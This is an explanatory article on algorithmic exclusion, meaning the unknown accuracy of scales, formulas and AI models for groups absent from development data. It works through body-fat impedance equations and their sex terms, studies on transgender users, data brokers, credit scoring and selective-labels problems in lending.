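# Algorithmic exclusion: unknown accuracy for groups left out of development data

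## What algorithmic exclusion means

Algorithmic exclusion occurs when nobody knows how accurate a measuring device, formula or AI model is for some group of people. This happens when its makers build and test it on a sample that includes nobody from that group, or nobody they can identify as a member. The system still produces results for members of the group. The lawyer Kendra Albert and the engineer Maggie Delano defined the term in *This Whole Thing Smacks of Gender* (2021), starting from a bathroom scale that estimates body fat and accepts only two genders. The economist Catherine Tucker, in *Algorithmic exclusion* (2023), used the same term for a different problem, in which a system returns no result because it lacks data about the person it is assessing.

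### An accuracy figure describes a system and a sample

Developers of a predictive system normally split their data in two. They use the training data to set the system's internal numbers and hold back the test data to measure how often the system is right about people whose data wasn't used in training. Development data means both parts together.

Suppose a developer tests a system on 1,000 people, none of them from group G. The system gets 900 right, so the developer reports 90% accuracy. That figure applies to those 1,000 people and, if the developer sampled them fairly, to the population they came from. The system's accuracy for G could be 97% or 40%, and the test result would be the same.

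Overall accuracy does little to expose the problem, even after release. If G makes up 5% of users and the system is right for 90% of everyone else, its overall accuracy would be 85.5% if it failed every member of G and 90.5% if it failed none of them. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about clinical systems in *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI*, where good average performance can hide harm to patients from groups with little data.

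### Unknown, and probably worse

Albert and Delano define a group as excluded when the development data left it out, or when nobody collected the information "in such a way as to make their needs visible". They conclude that performance for people outside the data is "unknown" and that in practice the algorithms "likely work less well" for them, two claims that rest on quite different grounds.

The system's accuracy on G is unknown because nobody tested it on G. This is true whether or not members of G differ from other people.

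A model is probably less accurate for a group missing from its training data, but this is a generalisation and could be false in any given case. Fitting picks the parameter values that give the smallest error across the people in the training data, so it doesn't account for ways in which a missing group differs. Accuracy may be no worse if the group doesn't differ in any way that matters to the prediction, or if its members are easier to predict.

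Albert and Delano support the generalisation with cases from wearable and medical devices. Fitbit step counters are less reliable for people who walk slowly or softly, which affects older people and people with mobility impairments. Early wrist-worn heart-rate monitors were less accurate on darker skin, though more recent evidence suggests that better algorithms may have closed that gap. In each case, somebody had already tested the device on the group, so its accuracy for them was no longer unknown. Researchers probably also test first the groups for which they expect problems, so a list like this may overstate how often devices are less accurate for untested groups.

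A system's accuracy for a group G is known if G is in the test data, even if G is absent from the training data, though that accuracy may well be poor. If G is in the training data but not the test data, the system's accuracy for G is unknown, even though data from its members helped shape the system.

### Exclusion and bias

Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, defines bias broadly, as prejudicial, inaccurate or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes that follow a person's racial, gender or other attributes. In practice, a researcher compares at least two numbers to show that a system performs unequally. For example, Albert and Delano cite a study in which pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate blood oxygen, missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White ones. *Predictive Representativity* (2025) evaluated skin-cancer classifiers trained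 on images from HAM10000, a widely used dataset, using an independent clinical test set from Colombia. Performance differed substantially by skin phototype, a grading of skin by its response to sunlight.

A finding of that kind requires test data that includes both groups and labels to tell them apart. Under exclusion, an auditor who calculates error rates for each group, a practice known as disaggregated evaluation, will have no row for G in the results, and a reader can easily mistake the missing row for evidence that there is no problem.

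In a later chapter, *Algorithmic Exclusion*, Albert and Delano (2022) argue that leaving a group out of a system's development is not "bias". Under Birhane's definition, however, if the system turned out to work badly for the missing group, it would have been biased against them all along, whether or not anyone had measured it. Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but measured bias and exclusion still differ in practice. Once someone has measured a bias, developers know how large the error is and whom it affects, and can start correcting it. With exclusion, someone first has to find members of the missing group so that the error can be measured.

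### Absent, too few, or unlabelled

A group can be missing because nobody recruited its members or because of how an analyst later cleaned the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) examined how researchers who study algorithmic fairness handle their datasets, and found that they often delete small groups or merge several into one category called "other". They often did this with protected attributes, the characteristics that mark vulnerable groups. The people affected were gone from the data, or no longer distinguishable, by the time anyone computed an accuracy figure.

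A group can also be represented by so few people that the system's accuracy for it remains almost as uncertain as if the group had been left out. If ten of the 1,000 people in the test come from G and the system gets nine of them right, the developer can again report 90% accuracy. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 92% for the whole sample, but from roughly 55% to nearly 100% for the ten members of G.

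Finally, members of a group may be in the data without being identified. Some of the studies behind body-fat equations had more than 5,000 participants, and Albert and Delano think it statistically unlikely that none of them was transgender. Nobody knows how the researchers classified those participants, so nobody can now separate out their results and check them. The equations' accuracy for transgender people is therefore entirely unknown, but the claim that it is probably worse is a little less secure, because these participants' measurements were used to fit the equations.

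In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk argue that such cases reflect a general habit of checking fairness only for legally protected groups. They draw on a review of 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI published between 2020 and 2024. This habit presumes that researchers already know who is at risk, and it leaves unchecked any group that nobody thought to label.

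### Tucker's sense: no prediction at all

Tucker explains her own version with the standard linear equation of social science:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan. X is a list of facts about the applicant, such as income and years of credit history. β is a list of weights, one for each fact, which the developer estimates from other people whose Y is already known. ε is the part of Y that the facts don't explain.

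Albert and Delano define exclusion as leaving a group out of the data used to develop β. Suppose the weights that fit group G are β_G. The system still applies β to members of G, so its prediction for those with facts X is off by X(β − β_G) on average. If β_G equals β, this error is zero and the system keeps its accuracy on G. Checking whether they are equal requires data on members of G whose Y is known, which the development data lack.

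Tucker defines exclusion as a gap in X. The weights may be excellent, but if an applicant has no credit history to multiply them by, the system returns nothing. In a later paper, *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion* (2025), Tucker compares this to satellite navigation in a tunnel, where the map is still good but the device no longer receives its location and cannot work out which lane the driver should take. She also acknowledges the gap in β, giving the example of speech recognition that struggles with women and non-white speakers because the training voices were too uniform. She sets this aside as a separate concern, alongside the literature on bias. Her scheme therefore places the gap in β closer to bias than to exclusion, whereas Albert and Delano refuse to call it bias.

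Her most striking evidence concerns data brokers, which compile and sell consumer profiles. In her 2023 account, researchers recruited 35,000 panellists and asked brokers to predict each one's age and gender. Her table lists 14 brokers, which had between 346 and 14,342 predictions each. Eight had fewer than 600, which is under 2% of the panel.

The table is weak support for the claim that predictions rarely exist. Its counts come from *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), and they cover only browser cookies that a broker had marked as male and that the researchers could check against the panel's own answers. A broker with 346 "male" cookies may have marked many others as female. That broker had also marked 33,303 cookies as belonging to people aged 35 to 44, and another, with 495 "male" cookies, had marked 32,724 that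 way. Both were right about 21% of the time, which is little better than chance because that age band makes up some 18% of internet users. Neumann and colleagues also point out that brokers record only the presence of an attribute, so missing data can't be separated from wrong marks.

Other work supports Tucker better. Kaplan, Mislove and Sapiezynski, in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage*, matched one broker's records to North Carolina voters. The broker had the correct age for 64% of white voters and 51% of Hispanic voters, and for the rest it had the wrong age or no matching record. Sapiezynski (2024) describes five field tests covering 15 brokers, in which better-off people were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one.

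Tucker gives two reasons for this pattern. Poorer people leave fewer digital traces because they have less access to the devices and connections that generate them. The traces they do leave are harder to link, because brokers match records by name, address, email or phone number, and this works less well for people who move often or change numbers. Boston had the first problem with Street Bump, an app that used residents' phones to detect potholes as they drove. Poorer neighbourhoods had fewer suitable phones and data plans, so they risked getting fewer repairs, and the city eventually had its own staff collect the data.

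Statisticians have standard ways of filling in missing values using data from similar people. Tucker replies that these methods need some data to work from, and that many excluded people have no row in the dataset at all. In her research on companies linked to credit bureaus, a missing input often led to no prediction. She wants AI legislation to name this failure alongside bias. One reason to do so is that it is easy to detect, because software can log when a required variable is missing. Exclusion through β leaves no such trace because the system still produces a result, as the bathroom scale does when it shows a body-fat percentage to whoever steps on it.

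A missing prediction does not always harm the person concerned. Tucker grants that someone who wants to avoid state surveillance may be better off without one. A loan applicant is usually worse off. The CFPB (2025), the US consumer-finance regulator, estimated that 2.7% of American adults, about 7 million people, had no credit record in December 2020. Another 9.8% had a record too old or too thin for a commercially available model to score. The agency also cut its widely circulated estimate of the number of adults with no record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million, because its old data left out some kinds of record. Most of the people it reclassified had a record but no score, so its estimate of the share of adults without a score in 2010 fell only from about 19% to 18%.

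Credit also shows how one kind of exclusion can turn into the other. Suppose a lender's development data includes only people with credit histories. If the lender then plugs in a typical history for an applicant who has none, the applicant receives a score instead of a missing prediction, but nobody has measured how accurate the scores are for people like them. Tucker anticipates that rules against missing outputs could push firms towards poor ones. She answers that a bad output can at least be analysed for what went wrong, which is true provided somebody later learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

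## Body-fat scales: a prediction equation that left people out

A body-fat scale measures a person's weight and how strongly their body resists a small electric current. It converts those measurements, along with facts the user enters such as height and gender, into a body-fat percentage using a prediction equation, a formula that researchers have fitted to a sample of people. This technique is called bioelectrical impedance analysis, or BIA. Albert and Delano arrived at their idea of algorithmic exclusion by looking into who was in such samples and how the equations use the gender entry.

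### From a current to a percentage

Salty water conducts electricity well, and fat conducts it poorly. Most of the body's water is in its lean tissue, so current passes more easily through a body with more of that tissue. A scale drives a weak current through one pair of electrodes under the feet and measures the resulting voltage with another pair. Voltage divided by current gives the resistance, R.

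The next step treats the body as a cylinder of uniform material, with length L and cross-sectional area A. A longer cylinder has more resistance and a thicker one has less:

R = ρL/A

Here ρ is the resistivity, a property of the material. A cylinder's volume is V = AL, so multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by L gives R = ρL²/V, which rearranges to:

V = ρL²/R

V is the volume of conducting water. Water makes up about 73% of a healthy adult's fat-free mass, which is everything in the body except fat. Dividing the water by 0.73 gives the fat-free mass, and subtracting that from the person's weight gives the fat. Someone who weighs 70 kg and has 36.5 litres of water would have 50 kg of fat-free mass and 20 kg of fat, or 28.6% of their weight. Because fat is calculated by subtraction, a 2% error in fat-free mass in this example causes a 5% error in fat.

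Real bodies violate every assumption in this chain. The current passes through the limbs and trunk one after another, so the thin limbs account for most of the resistance, according to *Bioelectrical impedance analysis-part I* (Kyle, Bosaeus and colleagues, 2004), a guideline paper for the clinical nutrition society ESPEN. The trunk can hold half the body's mass but contribute only 10% of its resistance. When doctors drained fluid from the abdomens of patients with liver cirrhosis, the BIA estimate of lean tissue barely changed. The formula uses height for L only because height is easier to measure than the current's path, which runs from wrist to ankle in the clinical test. The 73% figure is an average for healthy adults; it is about 75% in ten-year-olds and 80% in newborns.

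Most household scales send an electric current up one leg and down the other. According to Dupertuis, Jimaja and colleagues (2025), in *Bioelectrical impedance analysis instruments*, cheap devices of this kind tend to miss excess fat around the abdomen.

### How regression patches the model

Researchers make up for these failures statistically. They recruit a sample and measure each person's resistance, along with their fat-free mass using a more trusted reference method. They then choose the coefficients that bring the formula's estimates closest to the reference values across the sample.

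Kyle and colleagues note that before 1987 the equations contained only height squared divided by resistance. Later equations added weight, age, sex and other terms because these reduced the error, not because they came from the physics of the cylinder. Their coefficients correct for the cylinder model's average error in the people used to develop the equation, which depends on the shape of their trunks, the length of their limbs relative to their height, and the water content of their lean tissue. If another group differs in those respects, the equation can be wrong for them even when the electrodes work perfectly.

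Kyle (2001), in *Single prediction equation for bioelectrical impedance analysis in adults aged 20-94 years*, published what became known as the Geneva equation:

FFM = −4.104 + 0.518 H²/R + 0.231 W + 0.130 Xc + 4.229 S

FFM is fat-free mass in kilograms, H is height in centimetres, R is resistance in ohms and W is weight in kilograms. Xc is reactance, the part of the body's opposition to the current that arises because cell membranes briefly store charge. S is 1 for men and 0 for women.

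Take someone who is 170 cm tall and weighs 70 kg, with a resistance of 550 ohms and a reactance of 55 ohms:

| | S = 0 (female) | S = 1 (male) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4.10 | −4.10 |
| 0.518 × 170² / 550 | 27.22 | 27.22 |
| 0.231 × 70 | 16.17 | 16.17 |
| 0.130 × 55 | 7.15 | 7.15 |
| Sex term | 0 | 4.23 |
| Fat-free mass (kg) | 46.4 | 50.7 |
| Fat (kg) | 23.6 | 19.3 |
| Body fat | 33.7% | 27.6% |

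The same person, measured with the same electrodes, gets two body-fat estimates six percentage points apart. The gap is always 4.229 kg, so it is a larger share of body weight for light people (8.5 points at 50 kg) than for heavy people (4.2 points at 100 kg).

The sample was 202 men and 141 women, all healthy and white, with a body mass index between 17.0 and 33.8. The reference method was dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA), a scan that uses X-rays to distinguish bone, fat and lean tissue. The equation predicted well for the people it covered, with a standard error of 1.72 kg, so about two thirds of its predictions should fall within that distance of the DXA value. For a 70 kg person, 1.72 kg is about 2.5 percentage points of body fat.

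Kyle checked the result by double cross-validation, in which researchers split the sample, fit an equation to each part and test it on the other. This guards against an equation that fits only the participants used to develop it. The procedure can't show how the equation performs on people unlike anyone in the sample, because both parts come from the same population.

Other published equations give sex a different weight. Among those that Kyle and colleagues collected for estimating fat-free mass, the fixed term for sex ranges from about 2.7 kg to 6.2 kg. For a 70 kg person, changing the sex code would move the body-fat result by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the equation. Most of the samples were entirely Caucasian, and only a few studies included African-American, Hispanic or Native American participants. One equation for overweight women handles race in the same way as sex, adding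 2.55 kg if the woman is African-American. Kyle and colleagues warn against using any equation that hasn't been checked against a reference method in the population concerned. *Bioelectrical impedance analysis-part II* (2004), the companion guideline, concludes that BIA works well in healthy people if the equation suits their age, sex and race.

### What the sex term stands for

Sex in these equations is a proxy variable, an input that stands in for something nobody measured. Researchers presumably include it to capture the average difference in body composition between men and women. Albert and Delano found no BIA study that explained which bodily characteristics it used to classify people as male or female, or whether participants or researchers made that classification. Medical studies commonly record the sex assigned at birth based on the baby's genitals, which have no bearing on how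 an adult body conducts electricity.

That difference has several causes. Testosterone increases muscle and changes where the body stores fat. Albert and Delano add that men and women eat differently in some cultures, so part of the "sex" coefficient may reflect diet. Body geometry probably contributes too. If men carry more of their lean tissue in the trunk, where it has little effect on the measured resistance, a man will have more lean tissue than a woman with the same resistance, and adding a fixed amount for men corrects for that on average.

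Hormone therapy separates traits that usually occur together in the sample. *Nutritional Monitoring During Gender-Affirming Hormone Therapy*, a review by Tosi, Lisso and colleagues (2026), cites a meta-analysis in which trans men gained about 5.0 kg of lean mass and lost about 2.1 kg of fat in their first year on testosterone, though the certainty of that evidence was low to moderate. Trans women taking oestrogen generally lose lean mass and gain fat.

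New muscle adds weight and lowers resistance, and the Geneva equation already includes both. Comparing that 5.0 kg with the equation's 4.2 kg sex term therefore doesn't show that a year of testosterone moves someone from one code to the other. Suppose the person in the worked example is a trans man whose profile stays on female. If his reactance didn't change, his resistance would have to fall from 550 ohms to about 475 for the equation's estimate to rise by the full 5.0 kg. If his resistance fell only to 500, the estimate would rise by about 3.4 kg. The sex term covers whatever the other terms leave out, and only measurements on people taking hormones can show how much of that remainder changes.

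### The 10-point jump

Albert, who is nonbinary, tried a Withings smart scale that Delano had owned since 2012. To create a profile, Delano had to choose between pictures of a person in trousers and a person in a skirt, under the heading "gender". Albert thought the body-fat figure looked wrong. When Delano switched the profile from the skirt to the trousers, the figure dropped by 10 percentage points.

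Neither of them could find out which figure was closer to the truth. Withings doesn't publish its equations or describe the people it fitted them to. The only personal details it asks users for are gender, height, age and whether they are athletes. The Geneva equation would give a 10-point jump only for a person weighing 42 kg, and the equation with the largest sex term in the 2004 collection would do so only at about 62 kg. For anyone heavier than 62 kg, the Withings formula must respond to gender more strongly than either equation does.

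Albert and Delano point out that because the scale asks for gender, where a clinic might ask for sex assigned at birth, it may by luck give a better figure for trans men and trans women who have taken hormones for some time. The scale has no setting for nonbinary people. It also has no entry for race or ethnicity, so its formula cannot adjust for them. Evidence on whether it should is mixed. Some of the studies Albert and Delano cite found that body-composition equations need a correction for ethnicity, while another found that how much fat a person has matters more than race.

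Another Withings model was also inaccurate for healthy young adults, the sort of people most likely to be in its development data. *Withings Body Cardio Versus Gold Standards of Pulse-Wave Velocity and Body Composition* (Collier, McCraw and colleagues, 2020) tested it on 20 of them against the Bod Pod, a chamber that works out a person's volume from the air they displace. The scale's body-fat figure was off by more than 25% on average. With a 25% error, someone with 20% body fat would see 15% or 25% on the display.

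Albert and Delano compare this with a very strict threshold of 1.5% for acceptable error. The Geneva equation would fail that test too, since its standard error is 7% to 9% of the fat in the worked example. Still, an average error above 25% is bad by any standard. Exclusion is only part of the problem, because much of the trouble with this scale has nothing to do with who was missing from the development data. Withings says that its scales are for following trends and that users shouldn't rely on a single reading.

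### Reference methods have the same problem

Every figure so far for the accuracy of BIA is a figure for its agreement with another method, and those methods rest on samples and assumptions of their own. The Bod Pod and underwater weighing both measure the density of the whole body, D. One standard formula for converting density into fat, which several of the equations in the 2004 collection relied on, is:

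% fat = (4.95/D − 4.5) × 100

The formula is based on the assumption that everyone's fat has a density of 0.9 g/cm³ and everything else in the body has a density of 1.1 g/cm³. A body with a density of 1.05 then comes out at 21.4% fat. If that person's lean tissue had a density of 1.11, the true figure would be 24.5%. An equation fitted to such readings would reproduce the three-point error, and a validation study that used the same reference method would not reveal it. According to Albert and Delano, the density of lean tissue varies with age, sex and ethnicity, and researchers have tested these methods mostly on white people.

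DXA does not depend on that assumption, but it has other faults. Albert and Delano cite a comparison in which it significantly underestimated fat relative to CT scans, and Kyle and colleagues note that DXA machines from different manufacturers give different results. Dupertuis and colleagues describe all the reference methods as indirect. The only direct check is to analyse cadavers chemically, and the results would apply to people who resemble those cadavers.

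A study that compares BIA with DXA in transgender people can show how far the two disagree. Calling the difference an error in BIA assumes that DXA is accurate for this group, an assumption that looks fairly safe. Tosi and colleagues regard DXA as a strong measurement for people on hormone therapy. They see its main weakness in interpretation, because clinicians judge the result against sex-specific ranges derived from cisgender people.

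### Three remedies and their costs

Albert and Delano set out three ways to change the formula. The easiest is to drop sex and refit one equation for everybody, which a manufacturer could do with the data it already has. No user would have to declare a sex or gender, but the equation would be less accurate for people whom the binary fits. In a small example from the 2004 collection, Kushner and Schoeller fitted equations for body water to 40 people, with and without separating the sexes. Separate equations had standard errors of 1.66 kg of water for men and 0.88 kg for women, or about 1.3 kg overall if half the sample were women. The single equation had a standard error of 1.75 kg. For a 70 kg person, that is a typical error of about 3.4 points of body fat, compared with 2.6 for separate equations. The loss is modest beside the errors in the Withings test, though a sample of 40 people is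 too small to be conclusive.

An equation without a sex term is also not fully neutral, because its predictions lean towards those for the larger group in the sample. Men made up 59% of the Geneva sample. Replacing S with 0.59 in the worked example, as a rough stand-in for refitting, gives 30.1% body fat, which is closer to the male result than to the female one. Removing the term adds no new participants, so the equation's accuracy for transgender people remains unknown.

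Adding a third option would limit the loss of accuracy to people who choose it. Users who selected "male" or "female" would keep their present equations, and anyone else would get an equation without a sex term. Albert and Delano suggest that this could help some intersex people, nonbinary people who have not medically transitioned and would accept a less accurate result, and people partway through a transition. They insist that the new option must come with a new calculation. They cite Facebook as a cautionary example, because it let people describe their gender in many ways while its advertising system kept sorting them into men and women.

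They prefer to replace sex with the factors it stands for. Users could report their hormone status or body shape, perhaps as an optional step. Of the three remedies, only this one could make the scale more accurate for people in the missing group, but it is by far the most expensive. Researchers would first have to establish which factors matter, how to measure them cheaply and how much each contributes, and then recruit a sample that varies in all of them. Scale companies would also have to ask users about their hormones. Albert writes that they would not mind sharing this information if it were useful, but others might object.

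For now, Albert and Delano advise people who must choose between male and female settings to select male if their testosterone is in the normal male range and female otherwise. They recommend that manufacturers state the precision of their devices, publish their equations and explain why they ask for gender. They also ask whether fat-measuring scales belong in the home at all, but do not answer this.

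### What later measurements found

Since 2021 several groups of researchers have used BIA on transgender people and published the results, all from small samples.

Graungaard, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Is bioimpedance analysis feasible in transgender men?*, measured 10 trans men on hormone therapy with BIA, under both the male and female settings, and then with DXA. The BIA estimates differed significantly between the two settings. The study's registration, MedPath's *Is Bioimpedance Analysis Accurate in Transgender Males?*, shows that the team at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark planned for only 10 participants and excluded anyone with a body mass index above 35. With so few people, the study can show that the setting matters, as expected from the equations, but it cannot give a dependable estimate of the error under either setting.

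Tosi and colleagues conclude in their review that BIA agrees less well with DXA when the equation's sex does not match the person's physiology. This supports the suspicion that a wrong setting makes the estimate worse. It also implies that a well-chosen setting might work tolerably, a more hopeful conclusion than Albert and Delano's.

*Early body composition changes in trans women on low-dose estradiol* (2025) reports a more favourable result. The researchers measured 22 trans women with both BIA and DXA at the start of hormone therapy and again after six months. The two methods showed good agreement, and the researchers concluded that BIA can serve as an alternative to DXA. However, half of the measurements were taken before the participants had started hormones, when their bodies were like those of other people assigned male at birth, for whom BIA equations already exist. The other half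 were taken at six months, when their bodies were still changing. The result is therefore good evidence about the start of treatment but weak evidence about someone five years into it.

Valenzuela-Gallego, Becerra-Granados and colleagues (2026), in *Body Composition by Bioimpedance in Transgender Women, Cali, Colombia*, examined 25 trans women aged 23 to 66, of whom 22 reported present or past hormone use, mostly without a prescription. They ran the analysis twice for each woman, once as male and once as female, on a medical device with eight electrodes. Median body fat was 21.8% under the male setting and 27.7% under the female one, almost the same as the six-point gap in the worked example above. The study had no reference method, so it cannot show which figure was more accurate.

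The Cali results also show that the sex setting changes both the device's estimate and the range it uses to judge that estimate. The device estimated more fat for the women under the female setting, yet classed 7 of 24 as having too much, compared with 12 of 24 under the male setting. It classed muscle mass as normal for 16 of 24 women under the male setting and 4 of 24 under the female setting. Waist circumference, which the researchers measured with a tape, was too high for 5 of the 25 women by the male standard and 13 by the female one.

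The counts in this study are more informative than the p-values. The abstract gives a p-value of 0.005 for the difference in muscle categories, but the results table gives 0.002. The researchers compared the categories with tests designed for two separate groups of people, although both sets of readings came from the same women. They also report that the six-point gap in body fat was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). That is odd, because a sex term should push everyone's result the same way, and a paired test on 25 people would normally detect a shift of that size easily.

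Some devices estimate body fat without using the sex entered by the operator. Oberlin, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Selection of Sex Does Not Affect Body Composition When Using the InBody770*, scanned 11 women and 11 men twice in random order on a professional machine, entering them once as female and once as male. The women's average body fat was 33.6% in one scan and 33.5% in the other, and the men's was 15.1% in both. The 18-point difference between the women and the men therefore did not depend on the sex entered.

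This shows that a manufacturer can sell a working product along the lines of Albert and Delano's cheapest remedy. Machines like this one measure the trunk separately from the limbs, which may help by leaving less for a sex term to correct. That can't be the whole explanation, because the device in Cali also used eight electrodes and its results still depended on the setting.

Oberlin and colleagues' data don't support their further suggestion that people whose gender differs from their birth sex could choose either setting without losing precision, because all 22 participants were cisgender. The study also had no reference method, so it shows that the output is consistent, but its accuracy for transgender people remains unknown. The researchers call for tests on people taking hormones.

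Tanita, which makes body-composition scales, tells customers that it developed its formulas on the basis of gender assigned at birth, and that there is not enough research to adjust them for people on hormone therapy. It suggests changing the gender setting after a year of treatment but warns that the results may still be inaccurate. A year is a rule of thumb, since Tanita also cites research showing that body composition keeps changing after two years, faster in some people than in others.

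Two cases suggest why no single date for switching equations will suit everyone. *Accuracy of Anthropometric Equations in Estimating Body Fat Percentage in Transgender Men* compared four trans men's readings in an air-displacement chamber with estimates from equations that use body measurements, not electrical current. For a man six months into testosterone, the chamber gave 39.2% fat, and two equations for women gave 40.5% and 38.7%. For a man five years in, the chamber gave 32.2% and an equation for men gave 34.8%. This fits the idea that people move from one equation to the other over some years, but it rests on two people who also differed in weight and physical activity.

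According to Tosi and colleagues, as of June 2026 there was no BIA equation for transgender people and no validated setting for them, although Dupertuis and colleagues cite a list of 106 published equations. Tosi and colleagues advise using BIA mainly to follow one person over time. Albert and Delano, Withings and Tanita recommend much the same, reasoning that a constant error cancels out when a person compares two of their own readings.

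That reasoning holds for someone whose body is otherwise stable, but it is weaker during hormone therapy because the error can change along with the body. Sex hormones shift the balance of water inside and outside the cells, which alters resistance even if the amount of lean tissue stays the same. For the trans man whose resistance fell only to 500 ohms, the scale would show about two thirds of his new muscle, however consistently he used it. Tanita recommends starting a new series of readings after changing the setting, which accounts for the sudden jump but not the gradual drift.

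## Why accuracy for a missing group stays unmeasured

A group can drop out of a system's data at several points between the first study plan and the finished product, usually without anyone deciding to leave it out. Once the system is in use, mistakes about the group's members are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer, or nobody knows who belongs to the group, or both.

### How groups drop out during development

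Eligibility rules exclude some people before a study begins. Researchers fitting a body-fat equation want a steady relationship between electrical resistance and lean tissue, and illness disturbs it by changing how much water the body holds. The sample for the Geneva equation, for example, contained only healthy people. Such rules make an equation fit better, but the study then produces no accuracy figure for the people it excluded.

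Many developers of medical AI use electronic health records instead of recruiting participants, and these records cover only people who sought and received care. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, argue that transgender people are probably underrepresented in any such dataset, because stigma and lack of resources keep some of them away from doctors.

Even when a dataset includes members of a group, researchers may be unable to identify them. The "sex" field in a hospital record can hold the sex assigned at birth, the sex used for billing or the patient's gender identity. Some transgender patients changed the entry so that doctors would treat them with respect, and its meaning at a given hospital can depend on local rules about changing names. Albert and Delano found no machine-learning paper based on health records that explained how its sex data was gathered. Delano (2023) adds,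 in a summary of *Sex Trouble*, that the more than two dozen papers they reviewed overwhelmingly treated sex as binary.

One of their cases is a 2019 model by Marcus and colleagues for finding patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. Male sex was among its six most predictive inputs, and the model identified no cases among patients recorded as female. Marcus and colleagues wanted to calculate the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches, for patients of different gender identities. The records included transgender patients, and the hospital system had a field for gender identity, but too few transgender patients had received an HIV diagnosis during the study to calculate it.

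Data cleaning often removes small groups, and so do careful auditors. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, compared models on American census survey data and excluded groups with fewer than 25 people in the test set from the group comparisons. This is reasonable because in a group of 20, each error changes accuracy by five points. But the "worst-group accuracy" in such an audit is only the lowest among the groups that remain. The survey's nine race codes and two sexes make 18 combinations, of which roughly a dozen were large enough to compare. People in the others still counted towards overall accuracy, but the audit did not report their groups' accuracy separately.

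The test set usually comes from the same pool as the training data, so a group missing from one is usually missing from the other. External validation, which tests the finished system on people from a different source, helps only if the new source includes the group and records who its members are. Researchers can't measure accuracy for transgender patients at a second hospital if its records have the same ambiguous "sex" field.

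### The arithmetic of averages

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each group, weighted by the group's share of the people tested:

overall accuracy = Σ (group share × group accuracy)

The symbol Σ means adding up over all the groups. Suppose a system that answers a yes-or-no question is right for 96% of the people in a large group, who make up 98% of users. For the other 2% it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. Then:

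0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 50% = 95.1%

If a model is 96% accurate for 98% of users and 50% accurate for the other 2%, its accuracy for all users is about 95.1%. A developer whose test data leave out the 2% would report 96%, which overstates accuracy by 0.9 points for all users and by 46 points for the missing group.

Adding the missing people to the test would lower overall accuracy only from 96% to 94.1%, even if the system failed all of them. A test on 1,000 users has a margin of error of about 1.4 points at this level of accuracy, so a developer who measured 95.1% could easily attribute the difference from 96% to chance.

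An auditor who knows the overall accuracy and the large group's accuracy could in principle calculate the small group's accuracy by subtracting the large group's contribution from the overall figure and dividing the remainder by the small group's share, 0.02. But this division multiplies any error by 50, so if the overall figure is off by half a percentage point, the result for the small group is off by 25 points.

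### Why use does not expose the error

All of these calculations need the true answer for each person. Developers of a body-fat equation have it because they scan their participants with a reference method, but people who buy a scale don't normally get a scan to check its reading.

Users may not realise that there is anything to check. Albert didn't know that the Withings scale's fat figure came from an equation until Delano explained it, and thought a reader of the company's website could easily conclude that the scale measures fat directly. Researchers haven't done much checking either. Among the studies that Withings listed for researchers, Albert and Delano found only one that evaluated the body-composition readings.

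Complaints reveal some failures. Partnership on AI's white paper *Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making & Its Consequences* (2021) gives two examples that users exposed on social media: Google Photos tagged pictures of Black people as gorillas, and the Apple Card reportedly offered women lower credit limits. Users could notice these problems because a wrong photo label is obvious and people can compare their credit limits. But a user can't tell just by looking at a body-fat percentage that it is six points too high. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works for a group, particularly when it estimates something the user can't observe.

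Even when developers have labels to test a model against, those labels may be wrong for the missing group. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, warns that the labels developers treat as truth can be biased, including when an instrument performs differently between groups. Suppose a hospital checks a model that predicts low blood oxygen against pulse oximeters, which miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. When the model and the oximeter both miss a case, the hospital counts the prediction as correct. According to *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, observational data alone can't show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Comparing the labels with other health outcomes sometimes helps, but researchers may need a dedicated experiment.

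### Outcomes seen only for approved people

A bank that uses a model to predict default finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this situation and illustrated it with bail, where a court sees whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists published examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, financial auditing and content moderation.

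*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of missing answer. Some answers exist but nobody has looked for them, as when a patient has a disease but is never tested. Others never exist, as when a bank rejects a loan applicant and there is no repayment to record.

Lenders often train and test their models on approved applicants as if they represented all applicants. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) reports that the industry calls this the "known good-bad" approach. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues measured how misleading it is, using 1,967 small loans in Spain that the lender Monedo had approved at random. Of these, 66% went bad, meaning the borrower fell at least three consecutive months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 loans Monedo had approved in the normal way. Monedo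 historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. Assuming a 30% approval rate, about 78% of the applicants it normally rejected would have defaulted.

Kozodoi and colleagues then compared estimates of a model's quality with its real quality on the random sample. One of their four measures was the probability that the model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The real figure was about 0.80, and estimates based on approved applicants were typically off by 0.12. They reduced the error to about 0.01 with a method that gives each rejected applicant an assumed probability of default, for example from an existing scoring model, and simulates the missing outcomes many times. However, they needed the random sample to tell which estimate was right.

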